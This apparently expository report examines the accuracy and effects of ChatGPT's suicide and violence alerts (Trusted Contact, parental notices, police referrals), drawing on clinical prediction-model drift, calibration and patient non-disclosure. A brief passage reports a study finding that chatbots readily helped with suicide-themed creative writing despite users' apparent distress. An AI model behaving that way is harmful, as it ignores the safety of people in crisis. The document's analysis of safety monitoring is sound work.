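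Hospitals also plan for an alert that nobody answers. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact describes no further step if the contact is asleep or abroad, although ChatGPT continues to point the user to helplines. The announcement also mentions no way for the contact to report what they found. Asking the contact a few days later whether the concern was justified, for example, would give OpenAI some of the outcome data it lacks. Contacts would sometimes be wrong, and many would not reply, but even incomplete responses could show that a trigger was usually mistaken.

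Parents could tire of repeated notifications just as doctors tire of reminders. In a randomised trial of public health messages described by Ancker and colleagues, each additional message per week lowered by 41% the odds that recipients remembered the content.

### Referrals to the police

Police officers, unlike a parent or friend, can force a door, search a home and detain someone. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week, or one for roughly every 65 million weekly users, so the company is extremely selective about which cases it refers to police.

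Outsiders cannot judge from the number of referrals alone whether OpenAI selects the right cases. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. To estimate the positive predictive value of a referral, outsiders would need to know how often the police found independent evidence of a plan, found nothing, or never investigated.

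OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes another Florida case, in which a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded details about her. Police arrested him after a report from OpenAI, and he received eight years' probation. A court outcome like this is better evidence of a real threat than a referral or an arrest.

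The other story OpenAI linked to is less clear. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for about two months. According to the police, the messages pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) reports that the state police received the information in mid-June, indicating that he meant to act by 20 June. They arrested him on 19 June.

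Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything the platform had reported proved correct. The man denied intending to harm his son, and his lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy and the boy's mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by 20 September, and the investigation was continuing.

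This case is neither a confirmed plot nor a confirmed false alarm. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, which leaves open whether he was dangerous. The noose supports the concern about suicide, but it doesn't show that he planned to kill his son. The police had only a few days to act if the threat was real, but if he never meant it, a man who may have been suicidal lost almost two months of freedom because of what he typed.

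The defence objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because a sentence about killing can be a plan, an answer to a question the chatbot asked, or part of a story the two were developing, and the replies may be the only way to tell. They could also show whether the chatbot discouraged or encouraged him. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of this kind of evidence and stress that the full conversation is important. If the defence is right, the police and the judge had less context when deciding whether to lock him up than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to have when they read flagged messages.

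In a case from France, an alert led armed police to arrest a man who may have needed psychiatric treatment. According to the news aggregator Particle News, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him at the start of April. Officers searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked a chatbot questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities placed him in hospital against his will.

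## How scores lose accuracy after deployment

Developers set a score's weights and threshold using past cases. If patients, treatments or users change, the score can become less accurate even though nobody has altered it. Statisticians call this drift, or calibration drift when the predicted risks stop matching the observed frequencies. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, and that a good result from one hospital in one year shows only how the model performed in that place and time.

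### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had increased at four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a score threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

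| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the last row. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the patients who remained. The cancellations don't explain the 410 extra alerts a day, which staff had to handle during a pandemic.

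Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients did become dangerously ill, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. It was reasonable for Michigan to switch the alerts off if nurses could no longer act on them, but nobody knows how many useful warnings the hospital lost.

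### Four causes of drift

A model estimates the probability of an outcome from its inputs. Its accuracy can drift when the outcome becomes more or less common, when the inputs change, when the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, or when the system itself affects people.

| What changes | In a hospital | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | An infection becomes rarer, but its symptoms stay the same | More users are in crisis, but they write about it as before |
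| Inputs | A new machine gives different readings | Users adopt new slang |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Better treatment makes the same readings less dangerous | A phrase that signalled despair becomes a common joke |
| The system's own effect | An alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event | A friend who receives a notification prevents a suicide attempt |

A change in inputs is sometimes harmless. For example, if a hospital admits more old people, a model that already estimates their risk correctly remains calibrated. A change in how staff or machines produce the inputs is more dangerous. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, and whose X-rays had similar priority and came from similar scanners, the AUROC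 fell to 0.52. The model had relied heavily on clues that could disappear when a hospital buys new scanners or changes how it orders X-rays.

A score can lose accuracy for several reasons at once. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predictions. Surgery and aftercare had also improved, so a patient with the same risk factors was less likely to die. The AUROC did not decline steadily, because the score still ranked patients well.

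### Three measures of calibration

The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. A ratio of 1 is ideal. EuroSCORE's fell from 0.73 (4.1 / 5.6) to 0.37 (2.8 / 7.6), so by the end it predicted almost three deaths for each one that occurred.

The other two measures come from fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds, where a risk p has odds of p / (1 − p):

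log odds of observed risk = a + b × log odds of predicted risk

The *calibration intercept*, a, shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Statisticians usually estimate it with the slope b fixed at 1, and a negative value then means the model overestimates risk. The *calibration slope*, b, shows whether the predictions are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

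For example, if the calibration intercept a is 0 and the calibration slope b is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. In a hospital with equal numbers of both, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1 even though every prediction was wrong, so a company that reported only that ratio could hide a serious error.

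Calibration also varies between places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on patient groups from 16 countries. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, and the calibration slope was 0.50. In a new group of patients, the researchers would expect a ratio anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and about half the true number in another.

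### What long-term monitoring has found

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in patients at American veterans' hospitals. They used admissions from 2003 to build the models, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. The models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but they increasingly predicted too many cases as the share of patients with kidney damage fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

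The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also tested models of death within 30 days of admission. Among those models, a regression that penalised large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so a hospital can't judge the risk of drift only by whether a model uses machine learning. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance changes quickly instead of waiting for an annual review.

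More recent monitoring shows that a hospital system can easily overlook drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients. The score estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several of the agency's programmes treat the top 10% of patients as high-risk.

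| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the event | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Because the threshold was a rank, the score flagged the same share of patients even as fewer patients had the event, so monitoring only the number of flags would not have revealed the change. The lower base rate explains most of the fall in predictive value. It alone would have reduced predictive value to about 15% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so the change largely coincided with the pandemic, when some veterans may have stayed away from hospitals despite being ill. Removing the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

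A model's ranking can improve while its predictions become less useful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and run on the following six years. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

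Hospitals have little guidance on how to check whether a score is losing accuracy. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that American and European regulators stress the need for monitoring but don't specify methods, and that many health systems lack the expertise to do it routinely. Epic's second sepsis model had good results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, but the study used data from just after each hospital switched the model on, so it doesn't show whether the model loses accuracy over time.

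### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the base rate of a condition has changed, a hospital can correct the predictions without training a new model. A patient's predicted odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio that depends on the patient's readings. If the distribution of readings is the same as before, both among people with the condition and among people without it, the likelihood ratios stay the same and the hospital only needs to correct the base-rate odds.

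Suppose the base rate falls from 10% to 5%. The odds shrink by a factor of

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.474

A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 0.474 gives odds of 0.203, which convert back to a probability of about 17% (0.203 / 1.203). The correction lowers every patient's log odds by 0.75, which doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same.

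Without the correction, an alert meant for patients with a 30% risk would go off at a true risk of 17%. A hospital that could not change the model could raise the alert threshold to an uncorrected score of 47.5%, which now corresponds to a true risk of 30%.

The correction fails if the base rate fell for a different reason, such as a new clinic nearby taking many of the high-risk patients. Patients who still come to the hospital with a predicted risk of 30% are just as ill as before, so 30% is still right and lowering it to 17% would be a mistake. The hospital can't distinguish this from the earlier case using the overall base rate, so it has to group patients by predicted risk and check how many in each group have the event. A single correction factor would also not be enough if a new treatment had helped only some patients or if staff had changed how they took readings.

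*Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why its predictions are wrong. The Framingham score for heart disease, developed on a mostly white population, overestimated risk in Japanese American men and underestimated it in Indigenous Australians. Researchers replaced the original averages with those of the new group without explaining the errors. Recalibrating this way can be harmful if the records are wrong. If doctors miss many heart attacks in one group, recalibrating to the recorded number would lower that group's predicted risk and build the doctors' mistake into the score.

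### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

A model can also seem to overestimate risk because its alerts led to treatment that prevented the outcomes it predicted. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and its treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis, for each of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 300 would go into shock. The model flags all of them because its threshold is 20%, and early treatment prevents two-thirds of the cases, leaving 100. The ratio of observed to expected cases is now 0.33, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold.

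If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version would assign such readings a 10% risk. It would not flag similar patients, doctors would not treat them early, and 300 in every 1,000 would again go into shock. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that this makes recalibration difficult unless it accounts for treatment.

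The AUROC can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the hospital has another 1,000 patients with a 5% risk, whom the model does not flag. The flag's AUROC is 0.72 before anyone acts on the alerts. If treatment then reduces the flagged patients' risk from 30% to 10%, the AUROC falls to 0.59 because the two groups' outcomes are more alike. If the response to the alerts instead harms the flagged patients and raises their risk to 40%, the AUROC rises to 0.75.

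van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to a model with one yes-or-no input, used on the same mix of people before and after deployment. If nobody got the treatment before and high-risk people now do, a falling AUROC means that the policy helped and a rising one means that it did harm. Real scores have more inputs and real populations change, so a hospital can't use the AUROC alone as a test of benefit. But it shouldn't switch off a model just because the AUROC has fallen, either. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like Michigan's for Epic's first sepsis model may partly reflect successful treatment.

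A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital offers radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model seems more accurate than before. Retraining a model on such outcomes can then lower its predictions further, as Balcarcel and colleagues describe. If a hospital denies a life-support machine to a group with a predicted survival of 9%, and those patients die, the next version of the model may predict a survival of 0%.

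Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, acting on its predictions has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people whom the treatment neither helped nor harmed.

One model's effect on care can also distort the data that another model uses. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study with researchers at Mount Sinai in New York that found that using a model to adjust care can undermine both that model and others. A hospital would therefore need to know which patients any model had made predictions about, including models it no longer uses.

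### Measuring risk when people act on alerts

The simplest remedy is to record what staff did after each alert and when they did it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians nearly always follow them and the predicted events then become rarer, the alerts may be working. But the records alone can't prove it. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment helps. A chatbot company that asked parents or friends what they did after an alert would also collect more sensitive information about the user.

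A more reliable method is to withhold some alerts at random. The hospital can then compare how often the event happens in patients whose alerts were withheld and in those whose alerts were sent, which measures both the model's accuracy and the benefit of responding. Hospitals can also randomise whole wards or teams. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard such a trial as the best way to show that a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the gold standard, but note that a trial can take years and the model may become outdated in that time.

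Withholding alerts for an experiment is ethically difficult because someone may come to harm after the system has detected the danger. It is easier to defend while nobody knows whether alerts do more good than harm, and harder as evidence of benefit grows. A chatbot company could hardly justify hiding a teenager's explicit suicide plan from its reviewers in such an experiment. It could instead send extra alerts for a randomly chosen half of the cases just below its current threshold. The company would still send every alert it sends now, but some parents would get messages they didn't need, and the results would apply only to less serious cases.

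Researchers can also model the effect of treatment. For the patients in the septic shock example, a model would estimate a 30% risk without early treatment and a 10% risk with it. Retraining would then not make a treatable danger look like a low risk. Such a model needs data from randomised trials, or records that include everything that influenced the decision to treat. If doctors also relied on something they never wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked, the estimates could be wrong and lead others to withhold a useful treatment. If every patient above the threshold is treated, the records contain no similar untreated patients, so the hospital may still need to withhold some alerts.

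### Drift in AI products

AI products change much faster than hospital patient populations do. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, up about 100 million from months earlier. The new users may differ from earlier ones in age, language and reasons for using it. Slang also changes, even when nobody is trying to avoid detection.

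A new version of the chatbot can change both what users write and how the chatbot replies. If it asks more questions about feelings, users may disclose more. If it gives hotline numbers less often, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a classifier that reads the replies may lose a sign of risk. A trigger could therefore become more or less sensitive without any change to its own software.

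Conversation length can also affect accuracy. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It was describing the chatbot's behaviour, so this doesn't show that triggers weaken too. But if a company tested a trigger mainly on short chats, the measured accuracy may not hold for someone who has been writing for hours. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

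Some classifiers take the chatbot's embeddings as input. These are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and an update to the model can change them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings of two small models. The AUROC of a classifier for toxic comments fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A company that monitored confidence might see little sign of the failure.

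The harmful amount of random noise in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment is roughly 60% of an embedding's length, though they describe it as only 2%. Their formula adds about 0.02 in each of at least 896 dimensions, and 0.02 × √896 is roughly 0.6. That part of the experiment therefore shows only that a large change can ruin a classifier without lowering its confidence much, and real updates may alter embeddings in other ways.

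### Monitoring a trigger without outcome data

Companies seldom learn right away that a classifier has made a mistake, so its accuracy can decline unnoticed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one and raises an alarm when the gap is too large. It detected 87% of the changes introduced artificially into the inputs, after about 40 inputs on average. But most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a much bigger shift than a new slang word would cause. With mixed traffic like that of a real product, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed, which may be because the users are different and not because the classifier is less accurate.

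Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate how likely each of a classifier's decisions is to be wrong. Their software learns to do this from labelled examples, using the classifier's internal state, and can then detect drift without labels. They tested it by gradually adding ten kinds of harmful content absent from the training data. It detected all ten, typically once the new content made up 11.5% of the traffic. In 79 of 100 test runs, they restored the earlier performance with a limited number of new labels and without retraining the classifier.

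That would be far too late for a suicide trigger, since only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users make explicit suicidal statements in a week. A company would be more likely to notice a new way of expressing despair in time if it monitored only conversations about mental health, where such expressions would make up a larger share.

Sandoval and Topcu also point out that a classifier's block rate does not measure the harm it lets through. In the earlier example of a billion users, a trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.13% of users a week. If new slang halved its sensitivity to 45%, it would miss another 675,000 users with suicidal statements, but the flag rate would fall only to 1.07%, because most flags were already false positives.

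The share of flags that reviewers confirm would fall more noticeably, from 12% to 6%. But it would also fall to 6% if the trigger worked as well as before and half as many users were suicidal. Reviewers could tell the two causes apart by checking the random sample of unflagged users described earlier. In a sample of 100,000, they would find about 83 missed cases if sensitivity had halved, but only about 8 if the number of suicidal users had halved.

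Reviewers' standards can also drift. After months of reading alarming messages, reviewers may dismiss cases they would once have escalated. The company could check for this with the same unmarked test cases it can use to detect fatigue, by repeating them at intervals and seeing whether reviewers judge them differently. It would also need a fresh sample each time to find new slang, which the old cases would not contain.

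None of these checks measures calibration against real events. The number of flagged users who later attempt suicide could double without any change in the flag rate or in how often reviewers agree with the software.

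## How people and institutions change their behaviour around a score

A score can also lose accuracy because people know what it leads to. A nurse may write down a convenient number, a patient may deny having suicidal thoughts, and a hospital may change which infections it labels as sepsis. Some of this is gaming, which means deliberately altering the numbers to get a better result or avoid an unwelcome one, but much of it is habit or overwork, and some is reasonable self-protection. Retraining can correct a habit and extra staff can relieve overwork, but neither helps when someone has a good reason to hide the truth.

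### Breathing rates that staff estimate

Machines measure pulse and blood pressure, but on most wards someone has to watch the patient's chest and count breaths for at least 30 seconds. Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017), in *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, examined the records of 36,966 stays at six American hospitals in 2009 and 2010. On 75% of hospital days, the patient's highest recorded breathing rate was exactly 18 or 20. Heart rates were much closer to a bell curve. Even among 352 patients who entered intensive care with respiratory failure, the median highest rate recorded the day before was only 20.

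Badawy and colleagues conclude that staff often glance at the patient and write a respiratory rate of 18 or 20 to mean "normal". They inferred these errors from the pattern of recorded rates because they had no accurate count to compare with. *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, a small study of family doctors, had an accurate count. Doctors who counted recognised 86% of the patients breathing 22 or more times a minute, compared with 43% for doctors who estimated.

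A patient who breathes 22 times a minute scores 2 points on NEWS2 for respiratory rate. If the patient's total is 7 and the nurse writes 20 instead of 22, the total falls to 5. The patient still gets an urgent review, but the hospital no longer calls the emergency team. Nobody checking the chart would notice, because 20 is such a common entry.

Nurses in the American records were probably not writing a respiratory rate of 20 to avoid a call, even though 20 is the highest rate that scores 0 on NEWS2. The records date from before the first version of NEWS. On the older Modified Early Warning Score, a rate of 9 to 14 scores 0 and a rate of 15 to 20 scores 1, so a nurse who wanted a low total would have written 14. Badawy and colleagues point out that writing 18 or 20 for a healthy patient adds a point on this older score and can cause false alarms.

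Direct evidence of gaming would be totals that cluster just below a threshold, with more 6s and fewer 7s than expected. Badawy and colleagues studied breathing rates, not totals, so their study can't show whether this happens. There is little evidence that nurses adjust readings to avoid alerts, and habit explains the pattern better. Simple remedies can also change habits. *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019) describes a ward that put timers on its equipment carts and retrained assistants to count breaths while the automatic cuff measured blood pressure. The share of recorded rates within two breaths of a careful count rose from 36% to 58%, and each set of readings took less time.

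### Readings missed at night

In *Patterns in the recording of vital signs and early warning scores*, Hands, Reid and colleagues (2013) analysed 950,043 sets of readings from a year of records at a hospital in Portsmouth, England. Nurses entered readings on a handheld device, which computed a score similar to NEWS and displayed when the next set was due. The table shows how often the sickest patients had no readings in the next six-hour period, which began at noon for morning scores and at midnight for evening scores.

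| Score | Next set due | None from noon to 6 p.m. | None from midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Within 1 hour | 19% | 47% |
| 9 or more | Within 30 minutes | 13% | 31% |

These figures exclude patients who had no readings in the following 24 hours, so people who died or went home soon afterwards don't inflate them. Some of the missing readings may have been taken but not recorded, because nurses had to type in readings from continuous monitors by hand. Hands and colleagues suggest that nurses had competing priorities.

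Missing readings are a particular problem if they are more common in records that also contain a worrying value. In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) studied 16,795 sets of readings from 200 surgical patients. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a value that should have led to an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. One innocent explanation is that a nurse who finds a dangerously low blood pressure may go for help before taking the temperature. But a hospital that excluded incomplete records from an audit would lose many of the cases it most needed to check.

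For *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* (2019), Hope, Griffiths and colleagues interviewed 17 ward staff at a hospital in the south of England about why they skipped readings. Some patients with chronic lung disease scored 7 on an ordinary day, which made them due for hourly checks. Other patients were close to death, or had dementia and had finally fallen asleep. Staff agreed on such exceptions among themselves or asked a doctor to write them in the notes, but the hospital's database still showed the readings as late or missing.

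The hospital then began to compare wards by the share of readings they took on time, with a target of 80%. A reading counted as late once it was overdue by a third of the scheduled interval. Staff could not enter a reason for a delay, so a reading delayed because a nurse had spent the hour on a resuscitation still counted against the ward. Some staff found a setting that switched off the overdue warning and used it to skip readings without leaving a visible gap.

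This was deliberate gaming, although the nurses who did it often believed the patient was better off asleep. It also made the records less useful, because missed readings were no longer visible. Seventeen interviews can't show how common it was. Ten of the 17 interviewees also described benefits of the targets, such as fewer forgotten patients, and some said the score had caught deterioration they had not expected. Hope and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the data but letting nurses record a legitimate reason for a missed reading.

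### Why patients hide suicidal thoughts

People who have suicidal thoughts can still answer "no" to a question about suicide. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not told others about them.

*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2018) reports interviews with 26 Kaiser Permanente patients in Washington State who had answered "not at all" to a questionnaire item about thoughts of death or self-harm, then apparently attempted suicide within 60 days. Many said their answer had been true because they were not thinking about suicide at the time, and some attempts were completely unplanned. Ten of the 26 had been drinking. One man said he never spends days feeling suicidal because he acts as soon as the feeling comes. More honest answers would not have helped a clinician detect these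 cases, but a chatbot might detect one if the person wrote to it in that moment.

Others did have suicidal thoughts but hid them. They feared stigma, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, or an overreaction that would take away their control. One man found it hard to speak partly because he worried that his therapist would call his wife. AI companies offer a similar step, a message to a relative, as a gentler alternative to contacting the police.

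*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 people in therapy why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. These fears may be exaggerated, and *Non-disclosing youth* suggests therapists could ease them by explaining clearly when they would break confidentiality. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor partly out of uncertainty about the state's reporting laws.

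People may be more open with a machine than with a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, since suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day. But if some were hiding their thoughts from the interviewer, chatbot companies see distress that clinicians often miss.

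### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry.

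ChatGPT had recommended the American crisis line 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people.

Rottenberg's case is a strong argument for user-risk triggers, because the warning signs existed in writing for months and nobody who could help her saw them. OpenAI had no Trusted Contact feature then. But she had kept these thoughts from everyone who might have received an alert. Her case can't show whether she would have accepted their help or hidden these thoughts from ChatGPT too, had she known it could contact one of them.

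### Would users still confide in a chatbot that may alert someone?

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Most were already in treatment. Their most common reason for choosing a chatbot over a person, given by 62%, was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone. Another 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared that if they were hospitalised, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. Such self-protection is reasonable, and a company can't train users out of it.

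The participants also ranked six possible chatbot replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies offered crisis resources or a human, and three continued the conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the first three from that of the others, so +3 would mean that a participant ranked all the resource and human replies above the rest. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people most likely to need outside help thus had the weakest preference for it, though on average they were indifferent rather than opposed.

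Stated preferences may be a poor guide to what people do. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans to imagine chatbots with various privacy controls. The option to delete what they had written increased their willingness to confide more than any other control, but many doubted that deletion would work. Alerting a friend makes a promise of deletion harder to keep, because the friend may still remember the message after the company deletes the chat.

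If alerts do drive some people away, a company could easily overlook it. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis would write about suicide, and the trigger flags 90% of those who do. If 200 stop writing because they know about the alerts, the trigger flags 720 of the original 1,000, or 72%. A company that checked a random sample of unflagged conversations would still estimate a sensitivity of 90%, because the missing 200 have no conversations to sample. It would also see fewer flags, and might conclude that fewer of its users were in crisis.

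Those 200 would also lose whatever help the chatbot gave them. Let d be the share of users who stop confiding, s the share of the remaining cases in which someone gets an alert, B the benefit of an alert, and L the loss to a person who stops confiding. Alerts do more good than harm if

(1 − d) × s × B > d × L

With d at 20% and s at 90%, the benefit of an alert needs to be only about 0.28 times the harm of losing the chatbot. If there are only enough reviewers to act on 3% of cases, the benefit needs to be more than eight times that harm. Publicity about alerts can discourage any user, but only those whose cases get through review can benefit. A company with too few reviewers could therefore do net harm even if every alert it sent was helpful.

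Trusted Contact answers part of this objection because it is optional and users can remove their contact at any time. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT warns the user before any reviewer sees a conversation or any contact hears of it. This gives users about as much control as a company can while still sending an alert. The therapy clients mostly feared being locked up, whereas Trusted Contact asks a friend to check in.

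People who most fear becoming a burden are unlikely to sign up for Trusted Contact, because it could worry a friend. It therefore won't protect them, though it won't discourage them from speaking openly either. Parental notifications are less clearly voluntary, since a teenager may feel pressure to link accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them. No user opts into police referrals. Those referrals concern violence against others, but a suicidal user who reads about an arrest may not know that. The risk of driving people away is therefore a stronger argument against triggers that users can't refuse than against Trusted Contact.

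OpenAI could measure the effect by inviting randomly chosen groups of adults at different times to set up a contact. If those already invited wrote less about suicide in the following weeks than those not yet invited, it would probably be because some had begun to hold back. Everyone would keep the same protections in the meantime, so this experiment would be much easier to defend than one that withheld alerts.

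Some users may keep confiding but present their thoughts as fiction or use a second account. A trigger can't treat all dark fiction as a confession, because most people who write it aren't confessing anything. Chatbots also have trouble making this distinction. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Most models too readily helped with creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

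### Hospitals and companies judged by their numbers

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, usually pays more for a hospital stay with sepsis than for one with a simple infection, which encourages hospitals to use the sepsis billing code more often. But Medicare also publishes how often patients with that code received certain tests and treatments on time, which gives hospitals a reason to leave the code off when treatment was late. Hospitals can respond to both incentives without committing fraud, because official definitions of sepsis differ and doctors can honestly disagree about borderline cases.

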